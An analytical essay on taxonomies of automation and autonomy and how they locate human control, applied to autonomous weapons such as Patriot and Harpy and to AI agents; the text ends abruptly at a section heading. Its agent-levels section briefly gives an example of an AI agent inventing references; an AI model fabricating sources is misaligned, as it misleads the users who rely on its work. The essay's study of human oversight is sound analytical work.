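# How taxonomies of automation and autonomy locate control, and what use they are for policy on autonomous weapons

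## What do automation, autonomy and control mean?

Engineers, psychologists, armed forces and diplomats have all drawn up taxonomies that sort machines by how much they do without people. The early ones dealt with factories, cockpits and remote-controlled robots. Since 2013, states have also taken up the subject in discussions of weapons that can find and strike targets on their own. They hold these discussions under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting arms that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Much of the discussion is about how much human control remains once a machine takes over part of a task, and where in the system to look for it. The professions involved use the same few words for this, but often mean different things by them.

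### Automation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine carries out a function that a person could otherwise carry out. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, traces the term in human factors research back to a 1956 paper, which defined it as "replacement of man by machine or use of machines to control machines". By 1980 researchers were complaining that every definition depended on the system its author had in mind. A 1991 definition by Charles Billings of NASA, "a process that controls a function or task without human intervention", then became widely accepted. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, defines the term more broadly, as everything machines do to perform tasks for people faster, more accurately or more efficiently than people would. All of these definitions describe what happens to a task. For this reason, the German research institute bidt says in its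 glossary entry *Autonomous systems* that "automated driving" makes sense, because driving is the activity that the machine takes over, while "automated vehicle" strictly does not.

Autonomy is a machine's ability to perform a stated function without human input once someone has activated it. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey of 381 military systems for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses almost this definition. So does ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), which adds that the machine acts based on its current state and what it senses. Automation and autonomy overlap heavily. For example, a thermostat automates the job of turning a furnace on and off, and it has autonomy in that one function.

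Many writers take autonomy to mean more than automation. Andrew Williams, whom Boulanin and Verbruggen quote, calls a system automated if it follows preset rules, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict its output, and autonomous if it understands a higher-level intent and chooses among several courses of action. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, distinguishes automatic from autonomous weapons in a similar way. Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, treats a system as autonomous if it achieves goals under uncertainty, regardless of the method.

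Definitions disagree most sharply about who sets the goal. According to bidt, a 2022 international standard on AI terms reserves "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goal or domain of use without outside intervention, whereas in a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a human operator or another system assigns the goals. A missile that searches for radars by itself for hours is not autonomous under the first definition, because people decided what it searches for, but it could be under the second. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) reports that definitions mostly agree on an ability to operate and make decisions, but differ in how they describe the human part. Richer definitions also have a practical weakness, because the borders between automatic, automated and autonomous have proved hard to measure,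 as Boulanin and Verbruggen note. Anyone using the thinner definition must at least name the function, and the machine's sophistication remains a separate question.

### The thermostat and the person who sets it

In engineering, control is a cycle of monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting any mismatch (ISO/IEC, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, 2024). Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* opens with the example of a household thermostat. It is 50°F outside, and at six in the morning the desired temperature, or setpoint, rises from 55°F to 65°F. A sensor measures the room's temperature, a controller compares it with the setpoint, and the furnace turns on. The furnace shuts off when the room is slightly too warm and turns on again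 when it is slightly too cold. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the controller responds to the room's temperature, and the heat it calls for changes that temperature.

The same chapter uses a car's cruise control to show how much a feedback loop achieves. In its example, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill slope takes off 5 mph. If the driver wants speed r and the car fixes the throttle at r/10 degrees, its speed on a slope of w per cent is r − 5w, so a 1% hill slows it by 5 mph. If the car instead measures its speed and sets the throttle to ten times the gap between wanted and actual speed, its speed becomes (100r − 5w)/101. The same hill then slows it by only about 0.05 mph, although on a flat road the car settles about 0.6 mph below a wanted speed of 65 mph. The driver no longer chooses throttle positions but has more control over the speed than a fixed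 throttle would give, so handing over an action can increase control over its result.

Automatic control serves its purpose only if the machine measures the right thing. A thermostat near a lit fireplace can hold the living room at 68°F while someone in the study is cold. The control loop is working as designed, so only a person who knows what the heating is for would notice the fault. Some newer thermostats use motion detectors to learn when people are home and choose the target temperature themselves, so the machine can also set part of the goal.

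Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, generalises the arrangement of householder, thermostat and furnace. In supervisory control, a computer sits between the person and the process. The computer and the process form an inner loop, which runs quickly and by itself. The person and the computer form an outer loop, in which the person gives the computer subgoals and interprets what is happening with its help. Sheridan lists six jobs for the supervisor: to plan, teach the computer, monitor it, discover when it has failed or finished, intervene, and learn from experience. The link between the two loops typically carries limited or delayed information, which affects both what the supervisor can see of the process and any order to stop it.

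### Four powers

Control in the sense that matters for policy is the ability to set what a system does, to know what it is doing, and to change or stop it in time. It helps to break this into four powers, since a person can hold some of them without the others:

- setting the goal, including the limits within which the machine may pursue it
- choosing the action that serves the goal
- knowing the state of the machine and of the situation it is acting in
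- stopping or redirecting it before the effect occurs

The householder has given up only the choice of action. Knowing what the system is doing and stopping it have technical preconditions, which ISO/IEC sets out. The system must be able to show its state to whoever controls it, and must accept and execute that controller's instructions. The standard calls a system "out of control" when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or carry out instructions, for instance because communications have failed. Meeting these preconditions makes control possible, but isn't enough to make it effective, because the controller must also notice and understand the system's warnings.

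The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 shows that people can have the power to choose an action without knowing the situation, even when a machine has displayed it to them. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, who were under stress and expected an attack, mistook it for a combat aircraft descending towards them and chose to shoot it down.

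Control depends on time as much as on knowledge. Someone who sets a thermostat too high has hours to turn it down, whereas the British air-defence system Rapier takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. Even if both machines have an off switch, a person is less able to stop Rapier in time.

### What a taxonomy consists of

A taxonomy compares things, called its units, along one or more dimensions and sorts them into classes. The classes may be ordered, like the ranks on a scale from manual to fully automatic, or unordered. Boulanin and Verbruggen sort the autonomous functions of military systems under five headings: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability and health management (a machine's monitoring of its own condition). These headings are unordered, even though targeting raises far graver legal and ethical questions than mobility.

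Ordered scales cause problems when they combine two dimensions into one. ISO notes that one can judge a robot's degree of autonomy by the quality of its decision-making and by its independence from people. A landmine is completely independent, but its only decision rule is to detonate if the weight on it falls between two values. An elaborate image-recognition program that only advises an operator makes far more sophisticated decisions but relies on a person to act on them. Whichever of the two a single scale ranks higher, the ranking hides a difference that a policymaker would want to know about. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst on whom Boulanin and Verbruggen draw, separates three dimensions that people mix up under the word autonomy: the command relationship between person and machine, the sophistication of the machine's decisions, and the kind of function it performs.

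The unit a taxonomy classifies determines where it can locate control. A taxonomy of devices gives an air-defence battery a single, fixed label. A taxonomy of functions can show that the battery's computer always does the tracking but only sometimes decides to launch. A taxonomy of missions may put the same battery in one class on a night when every launch needs approval and in another when the crew has switched it to automatic. The classification also depends on the place and the air traffic. A taxonomy of organisations can include the people who trained the crew, supplied the flight paths of civilian aircraft and chose the mode.

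Boulanin and Verbruggen prefer to describe individual functions as autonomous, because they consider autonomy imprecise, if not meaningless, as a general attribute of a whole system. This seems right, since a ship that steers itself but has a hand-aimed gun poses a different problem from a hand-steered ship whose gun aims itself. But a list of functions can also mislead, because the decision to fire may be listed as the operator's even when everything the operator knows about the target comes from the machine.

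### From finding a target to striking it

In an attack, a person or machine detects an object, identifies it, tracks it, selects it as a target and applies force to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, groups these steps into two critical functions. The first is selecting a target, which includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it, and the second is attacking it. Navigation and refuelling are not critical functions.

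A machine identifies targets by comparing sensor data with a target profile, the sensor pattern the weapon treats as a target. In the weapons Boulanin and Verbruggen examined, the profiles were mostly simple: shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, and the sound signature for a submarine.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, puts three main rules on attacks:

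- Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. It also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to be expected would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions in attack oblige those who plan or decide on it to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

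A target profile covers only a fraction of this. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that existing target-recognition software applied distinction very crudely, by ignoring anything that didn't match the profile. It could not tell whether civilians were near the target, which the other two rules require someone to consider. The only system they knew of that could detect a sign of surrender was a South Korean sentry gun, since retired, which could recognise raised arms. Better sensors and software can improve the matching, but proportionality is harder to automate because it weighs expected harm against the advantage a commander hopes to gain, which no sensor on the weapon can measure.

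### Four test cases

Patriot is an American missile system that defends an area against aircraft and missiles. In 2003 it shot down two friendly aircraft. Its radar detects and tracks approaching objects, and its computer identifies threats and ranks them by preset criteria. Air-defence systems generally use trajectory and speed to do this. A commander decides to activate the system. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe two modes of engagement. In one, an operator must approve each launch. In the automatic mode, the system launches by itself at whatever meets its criteria, while the operator watches and can abort.

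Harpy is an Israeli loitering weapon, a munition that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. People choose the area and the type of target, enemy radar, and launch Harpy from a ground vehicle. It then flies to the area, searches for radar emissions, selects an emitter and attacks it. Saxon describes the decision to launch as the last human decision. The manufacturer told Saxon in 2015 that a person always takes part in target acquisition, but its promotional material described Harpy as detecting, engaging and destroying radars autonomously. Boulanin and Verbruggen's account supports the promotional material. They describe the original Harpy as completely autonomous after launch and say that the later Harop and Harpy NG have an approval mode.

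The third case is a small attack drone with homing software. A pilot flies it by video link, finds and identifies an object, and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the object and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link is lost. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that in the vast majority of guided munitions, autonomy is used to carry out the attack and not to select the target. The same is true of this drone, provided the software keeps tracking the object the pilot marked.

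A target-recommendation system is software that searches intelligence data, such as images or phone records, and proposes people or places as targets. An analyst or officer approves or rejects each proposal. Other people then plan the strike, and a separate weapon, with or without a crew, carries it out. The software does much of the finding and identifying but never applies force, so a taxonomy that classifies weapons does not cover it.

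## How much of a decision does the machine make, and at which stage?

A taxonomy of decisions can cover target-recommendation software as well as autopilots, whereas a taxonomy of weapons leaves that software out. Psychologists and engineers developed the best-known taxonomies of decisions for aircraft, control rooms and remote-controlled vehicles. Some rank systems by how much of a decision the computer makes. Others split the path from sensing to acting into stages and rate how automated each stage is. A recent taxonomy for AI agents ranks them by the role left to the user.

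### Ten levels for underwater vehicles

Early researchers divided work between people and machines one function at a time. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a list of what each did better. According to the list, people were better at perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgment, and machines were better at responding quickly, repeating routine tasks and doing many things at once. Designers could then give each function to the better performer. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes two rival strategies. One is to automate everything possible and leave the operator the rest, and the other is to automate a function only where that is cheaper than hiring someone. All three strategies assign each function permanently to the person or the machine. Sheridan later pointed out that Fitts's list is useful only with data on the particular setting, which mostly don't exist.

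Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied a problem that none of these strategies fitted: how to control remote vehicles that search underwater, recover objects and handle tools. Deep work was dangerous for divers, and computers were becoming smaller and cheaper, but nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do such jobs alone. An operator and a computer would have to share each job, and Sheridan and Verplank set out ten ways of dividing it. Their original table fills three pages. The one below follows a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992, with an added column showing what each level leaves to the person.

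| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do about the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose any of them and carry it out |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose among the few and carry one out |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follow the suggestion or ignore it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
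| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a limited time | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learn of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Ask about it afterwards |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | Learn of it if a report happens to come |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

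The computer takes over the choice of action gradually. At level 2 the operator sees every option. At level 3 the computer has already removed some, and the operator may not notice that a good one is missing. At level 4 only one is left, and an operator who rejects it has to find an alternative without help.

Between levels 5 and 6, the operator goes from approving actions to having a limited time to veto them. If the operator is busy, confused or out of radio contact, nothing happens at level 5, whereas at level 6 the action goes ahead. Suppose a computer proposes 60 actions an hour and the operator has time to examine 20. At level 5, a conscientious operator approves at most 20 and the other 40 wait. At level 6, those 40 go ahead unexamined. The scale also doesn't specify how long the operator has to veto an action, so a system that allows six seconds ranks the same as one that allows six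 hours.

From level 7 upwards the operator can't prevent the action, and the levels differ only in what the operator finds out. A report after the event still lets the operator correct the settings before the next action. At level 8 the operator must think to ask for a report. At level 9 the computer's program determines which actions it reports, and at level 10 it need not report any.

Control consists of four powers, which are setting the goal, knowing the situation, choosing the action and stopping it. The scale describes choosing and stopping well but has no rank for setting the goal. It covers what the operator knows only after the action, so level 5 applies both to an operator who approves on good information and to one who approves blindly. The officers of the Vincennes themselves decided to fire, but they had a false picture of the aircraft.

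The Patriot missile system shows another gap in the scale. Its approval mode is level 5, and its automatic mode is level 6 if the crew can prevent a launch. If they can only abort a missile already in flight, no level fits, because the scale doesn't include actions that start without permission but that a person can still stop.

Later papers reworded the scale and changed what it covers. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) contains the version Gawron reprints, which applies only to the selection of decisions and actions. In Sheridan's 1992 wording, a computer at level 8 or 9 informs the person after it has acted. The 2000 wording drops "after execution", so a computer that sometimes gives advance warning could arguably count as level 9. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris cut the list to five levels: no automation, decision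 support, a computer that acts with the person's consent, a computer that acts unless the person vetoes it, and full automation. Their list still separates approval from veto, but it no longer distinguishes levels by what the person is told. Gawron also mentions aircraft operators who recognise only three levels: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and flight computer engaged for hours. These levels depend partly on how long the machine has been flying, which the ten-level scale leaves out.

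A level of automation applies to one function at a particular time. Inagaki gives the example of steering an airliner horizontally and vertically. Pilots usually do both at take-off, may hand vertical steering to the automation during the climb, often hand over both while cruising, and may take one back for the descent, so no single level describes the aircraft. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan apply the idea to military command and list finding appropriate levels of automation among ten challenges for the operators of networked forces.

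### Four stages, each with its own level

The small attack drone with homing software also doesn't fit the ten-level scale, but for a different reason. The computer contributes nothing to the choice of target, which would be level 1, and then flies the attack by itself even if the radio link fails, which looks like level 10. Averaging the two levels would describe neither part. Parasuraman and colleagues deal with this by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A machine can do each to a different degree. Inagaki illustrates the stages mostly with examples from aviation.

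Radar automates the acquisition of information. More active systems also highlight or withhold some of it. If an engine catches fire while an airliner is taking off, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has reached, say, 400 feet, or until perhaps 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the pilots must commit to taking off. Designers delay the bell to avoid distracting the pilots at a critical moment. The machine therefore affects the pilots' decision before any decision aid has suggested anything.

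Analysis turns data into a prediction or a picture. For example, one ground-warning system compares an aircraft's position, altitude and path with a terrain database, and can show the ground in red, amber or green according to its height relative to the aircraft.

At the decision stage, the collision-avoidance system TCAS tells pilots to "climb, climb, climb", and they should start the manoeuvre within five seconds. Inagaki puts TCAS at level 4, because pilots may disregard the advice when they are certain it's wrong.

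One machine can have several levels of action automation. The user of a photocopier, for example, can have it sort and staple the copies, have it only sort them, or do both by hand.

The ten levels fit the decision stage much better than the others. It is unclear, for example, what a veto over acquiring information would be. The wording is a problem even for the action stage. Inagaki puts TCAS at level 4 there as well, reasoning that it has no mechanism to start the climb, but level 1 would fit equally well, since the pilots do all the flying. Parasuraman and colleagues describe each stage as a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, which is vaguer but avoids describing one stage in words meant for another.

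Parasuraman and colleagues also offer a procedure for choosing levels. A designer picks a provisional level for each stage and evaluates it first by the primary criteria, which are its effects on the operators' workload, grasp of the situation, readiness to trust the machine too much, and skills over time. The designer then applies secondary criteria, including the automation's reliability and the harm a wrong decision or action would cause, and may have to revise the level. For a weapon, the secondary criteria would count heavily against a high level at the decision stage, because nobody can undo a strike.

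The model seems a less objective basis for such choices than Parasuraman and colleagues claim. There is no formula for weighing a lighter workload against a loss of skill, so two careful designers could choose different levels of automation. The model also puts the operator's performance first, and people the system might harm count only among the consequences of an error.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided the task differently, into four roles: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. A person, a computer or both together can hold each role. That allows 81 combinations in principle, and their taxonomy uses only some of them. They present it as applicable to a wide range of physical and mental tasks. When they tested it in a simulation, the effect on people depended on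 which role the computer held.

The split between generating and selecting options is useful for describing target-recommendation software. The software generates the candidates and an officer selects among them, so the taxonomy shows directly that the officer is choosing from a list the software generated. In the four-stage model, one has to infer this from a level of 3 or 4 at the decision stage. But the taxonomy's monitoring function combines gathering data with interpreting it. An officer who looks at raw images and one who looks at a computer's summary of them could both be monitoring, and that difference is large when the decision is whom to attack.

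### Writing a system as four numbers

With the four-stage model, a system can be rated using four numbers, one for each stage. In the table below, 1 means that people do the stage, 7 means that the machine does it and reports the result, 8 means that the machine does it and gives details only when asked, and 10 means that the machine works with no human input or oversight. The numbers from 2 to 6 mean the same as on the ten-level scale. The ratings are rough judgments, and another assessor might well change several by a point or two. They are based on the assumptions that Harpy sends nothing back to its crew and that the drone has lost its radio link.

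The last row covers an imaginary artillery system. Human observers find an object and choose its type from a short list on a screen. A computer then decides which of the reported objects to hit, fires guided shells that nobody can call back, and reports its decisions.

| System | Acquire | Analyse | Decide | Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, approval mode | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
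| Patriot, automatic mode | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Harpy, original version | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attack drone with homing software | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 3.25 |
| Target-recommendation system | 8 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5.25 |
| Automated artillery (imaginary) | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 5.25 |

The target-recommendation system and the artillery have the same average, but people control opposite ends of the process. People decide whether to strike and carry out the strike when they use the recommendation system, but they depend on software for most of what they know about the target. With the artillery, they observe the area themselves but have no say in whether the guns fire at what they find.

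The average reflects changes within a single system just as poorly. When a Patriot crew switches from approval to automatic mode, the average rises by only a quarter of a point, although the crew must now act to prevent a launch rather than to permit one.

A government could turn these numbers into a rule by capping either the average or the score at a single stage. A cap of 6 on the average would allow the drone, the recommendation system and the artillery. Requiring a person to approve every attack, which means a cap of 5 at the decision stage, would allow the drone, the recommendation system and Patriot in approval mode, but not the artillery. Requiring a person to identify every target would allow the drone and the artillery, but not the recommendation system or Patriot in either mode. Only the drone would meet both of these requirements.

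The levels also shouldn't be averaged because they are ranks, and the scale doesn't define the distance between them. Level 8 isn't twice as automated as level 4. If someone merged levels 7 to 10 into a single level 7, because the person can't prevent the action at any of them, the two systems would no longer tie, even though neither had changed. The recommendation system would average 4.75 and the artillery 4.5.

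Scoring each of the four stages separately avoids this problem, but it still treats the stages as independent. A 4 at the decision stage means that an officer can reject any proposal, which is a real power. But if software has chosen and interpreted the data, the officer may have nothing to check the proposal against. A 4 at this stage therefore represents less human control when the two earlier stages score 8 than when they score 1.

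The numbers also don't show who set the goal. Harpy gets four 10s even though people chose the area it searches and the type of radar it attacks. It would get the same scores if they had chosen an area ten times as large.

### Can automation and human control both be high?

All of these scales run from the person to the machine, which suggests that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that this view has misled designers for decades, including those who drew up the six levels of driving automation. Sheridan had remarked in 2000 that people took the published levels "more seriously than were expected", and in 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called levels of autonomy an unproductive basis for planning development.

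Shneiderman replaces the line with a plane. One axis runs from low to high automation and the other from low to high human control, which gives four regions:

- High automation with low control suits tasks that leave no time to intervene, such as firing an airbag, regulating a heartbeat or defending against incoming weapons.
- High control with low automation suits activities that people want to master, such as playing the piano.
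- Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both.
- Most complicated and poorly understood tasks need both to be high.

One of Shneiderman's examples of a successful combination is the surgical robot, which lets a surgeon make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach organs.

There is good evidence that a machine can take an action away from people and bring the outcome closer to what they want. Cruise control takes over the throttle and gives the driver a steadier speed. Inagaki describes a fatal accident in which this kind of automation was missing. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a terrain warning and tried to climb, but forgot that they had extended the speed brakes earlier to descend. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash.

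The trade-off remains, however, for a single decision that someone must either make or hand over, and there Sheridan and Verplank's line is correct. Inagaki distinguishes between sharing control, where a person and a computer work on one function simultaneously, and trading it, where one or the other is responsible at any given time. Power steering shares control and adds to what the driver can do, but a launch decision can't require a person's approval and go ahead without it at the same time. Shneiderman's objection holds against those who apply the line to a whole system, or who confuse control over an action with control over its result.

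Shneiderman's placement of weapons is less convincing. A land mine detonates without anyone's approval, which is level 10 on the older scale, yet his scheme gives it low automation. Automation here seems to mean technical sophistication rather than independence from people. The defensive weapons he places under low human control include systems like Patriot, whose crew can increase its control by switching to approval mode. A weapon's position in the scheme therefore depends on its mode, and the time available for a decision helps determine which modes are practical.

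Shneiderman names the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, as an example of excessive automation. Its flight-control software relied on a single sensor, the manual didn't describe the software, and the pilots weren't trained to override it. The ten-level scale describes this case rather well. The software acted without approval and the pilots didn't know it existed, which puts it close to level 10. The problem Shneiderman calls excessive automation was largely that the pilots lacked knowledge of the software and a way to stop it.

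Shneiderman also says that the four-stage model, like the original scale, implies that full automation is the goal. This claim is hard to reconcile with a procedure that tests each proposed level of automation by its effects on people.

For policy, the main weakness of the two-dimensional scheme is that neither axis has ranks or units. A manufacturer could place a target-recommendation system in the best region by pointing to powerful software and an officer who approves every target. The scheme provides no way to determine whether that officer exercises much control or hardly any. Under the old scale, the manufacturer must at least specify whether the officer approves targets, vetoes them or is only informed of them.

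### Ranking AI agents by the user's role

Software agents built on language models have prompted new scales of autonomy. These agents act in a computing environment, for example by opening web pages, writing code or editing files, and one request can lead to hundreds of small decisions. Assigning a level to each decision would be impractical. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead rank agents by the user's role over the whole task. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement.

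| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | Controls the user has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | Starts or approves every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out parts of the task | Can edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Can pause the agent and request changes |
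| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when stuck or before consequential actions | Approves those actions, and can set the conditions for asking |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Can read the logs and use an emergency off switch |

They show how the levels differ by giving the same agent the same request at each one, to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 2, a user who sees the agent inventing references can take over that part of the work. At level 3, the user can only stop the agent at some step and tell it what to redo. At level 4, the agent chooses the datasets itself, asks for a password when it needs one, and proposes a format for the final report, which the user confirms or rejects. At level 5, the user gets a finished report.

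Because the model, the tools and the computer stay the same throughout, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every step, while a weak one can run unsupervised on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. Regulators could therefore restrict an agent's tools, its freedom to act without asking, or both.

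Sheridan and Verplank ranked what a person can do about a proposed action. Feng and colleagues also rank whether the user can take over the work, which the older scales did not. The user can take over fully at level 2 but may be unable to at level 3, well before the user's role is reduced to approval.

The two scales also differ at the top. Level 10 of the older scale leaves the person with no information and no way to intervene. An observer at level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale has full logs and an off switch, but cannot correct a single step without shutting everything down. A weapon that its crew could neither monitor nor call back would lack the minimum controls they require even of a fully autonomous agent.

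But Feng and colleagues' levels do not distinguish approval from veto. An agent that announces each consequential action and proceeds unless the user objects within a minute does not clearly fit level 4 or level 5. At level 4, the agent needs approval for consequential actions and takes all others without asking, so the approver's control depends mainly on which actions count as consequential. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not reliably recognise these actions. They also leave open how to keep a disengaged user from rubber-stamping the agent's requests.

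Requiring a user's approval can do little to reduce risk, even when the user is paying attention. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a single simple approval to do so. The second agent would score as safer on a test of what agents can do unaided, although the two pose similar risks in practice.

A bigger problem for anyone interested in human control is that Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, even if that is another AI agent. An agent could then rank at level 1, with its operator directing every action, even though no person is involved. The definition makes sense for engineers who want several agents to work together, but a policymaker who borrowed the scale would have to add that the user must be a person.

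The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows that other scales for agents use the same numbers for different things. One scale starts with a system that can do a single automated task, moves to one that can do a range of them, and ends with one that does all tasks without oversight, so it mixes breadth with independence. Another, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, names the role of the AI, and its higher levels become available as capabilities grow. At its level 2 the AI is a consultant that a person calls on for advice, whereas at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant and the AI calls on them. A regulation that mentioned "consultant-level autonomy" would be unusable unless it specified the scale.

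The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts the five roles from the scale by Feng and colleagues. It calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. A third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The certificate would hold only for a stated set of tools and a stated environment, and a developer who changed either would have to renew it. If weapons were certified this way, new software or a different theatre of operations would require a new assessment. This is a sensible condition that a fixed label for a device can't include.

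The test they sketch for assigning levels is less sound. An evaluator first runs the agent without help. If it falls short of a set success rate, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds. The agent's level is the one that matches the least help it needed. But the scheme depends on separating capability from autonomy, and how much help an agent needs depends heavily on its capability. An incompetent agent that rarely consults anyone could get a low autonomy level because it needed so much help, and a user who relied on that level would expect far more say over its actions than its designers had provided.

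## Can people still control a machine they only watch?

Anyone who uses levels of automation to judge human control is also making a prediction about people, for instance that someone with a veto will notice when to use it. Psychologists have tested such predictions for about thirty years, mostly by having people work with a machine and seeing how they cope when it fails.

### When the expert system stops

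In 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions, and compared the five levels of automation on their own scale. People who had relied on the program were slower to make decisions after it failed. Slower decisions were associated with poor situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening, what it meant and what would probably happen next. Gawron reproduces a graph from the experiment in which the share of correct responses was highest among people who had worked with manual control before the failure and lowest among those who had worked with full automation.

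Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. To them, a person who has lost track of a process is out of the loop even if that person still holds a veto. In arms control, "out of the loop" usually describes a weapon that nobody can stop once it is running.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program pick a route may take in much less from the same screen than someone who has to look things up and compare them to make the choice. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley adds that people monitor a machine less well when they trust it, and that automation can change the feedback they get. Endsley concludes that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. If so, making a machine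 more reliable also makes its remaining failures harder to handle.

### Eighteen experiments

The main attempt to combine such results is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The meta-analysis tested for what they call the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

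To combine the experiments, the researchers had to rank the conditions in each one. They counted a system as more automated if the machine did more at the same stage of a task or also took over a later stage. They considered a ranking impossible if one system had more automation early in the task and the other had more at the end, but none of the 18 experiments required such a comparison. A target-recommendation system and an artillery battery that chooses among targets reported by human observers differ in this way, so a government can't use the meta-analysis to determine which would leave people better able to cope with a failure.

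For each experiment, the researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. With three levels of automation there are three pairs of levels to compare. If performance is better at the higher level in all three pairs, tau is 1. If it is better in two and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, and if it is worse in all three, tau is −1. The researchers treated differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. These are the averages:

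| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Of these findings, the benefit in routine work has the strongest support. The reduction in workload just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the loss of awareness barely met it. Five of the eleven experiments on awareness found a loss, four found no effect, and two found that people were more aware with more automation.

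The losses seemed to grow sharply when the machine went from analysing information to helping select the action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers attribute this to people staying more aware of the situation when they choose the action themselves. However, they found the boundary only when they searched the finished data for patterns, and the −0.90 appears to rest on just two of the six experiments, because the others didn't measure performance after a breakdown. If further experiments confirm the boundary, it would be a good reason to let software sort and interpret sensor data but leave the choice of target to people. The current evidence is promising but would be a weak basis for a treaty rule.

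The results also do not show that less automation is safer overall, because that depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose that at a low level of automation, crews make a mistake in 3% of routine cases and in 20% of the cases where the machine fails, while at a high level the figures are 1% and 80%. If the machine fails in 1% of cases, a thousand cases produce about 32 mistakes at the low level and 18 at the high one. If it fails in 5% of cases, they produce about 39 and 50. With these invented figures, the two levels produce equal numbers of mistakes at a failure rate of about 3.2%. The failure rate depends on where, and against what, people use the machine, so the safer level can differ from one war to another.

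The failures in the experiments also differ from those that matter most with weapons. To measure performance after a breakdown, the experimenters took the automation away completely, and people had to do its work by hand. But targeting software that mistakes a civilian lorry for a rocket launcher keeps running normally, so nobody has to take over. With the original radar-hunting Harpy, nobody could take over even after noticing a mistake.

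### Do the results hold for experts?

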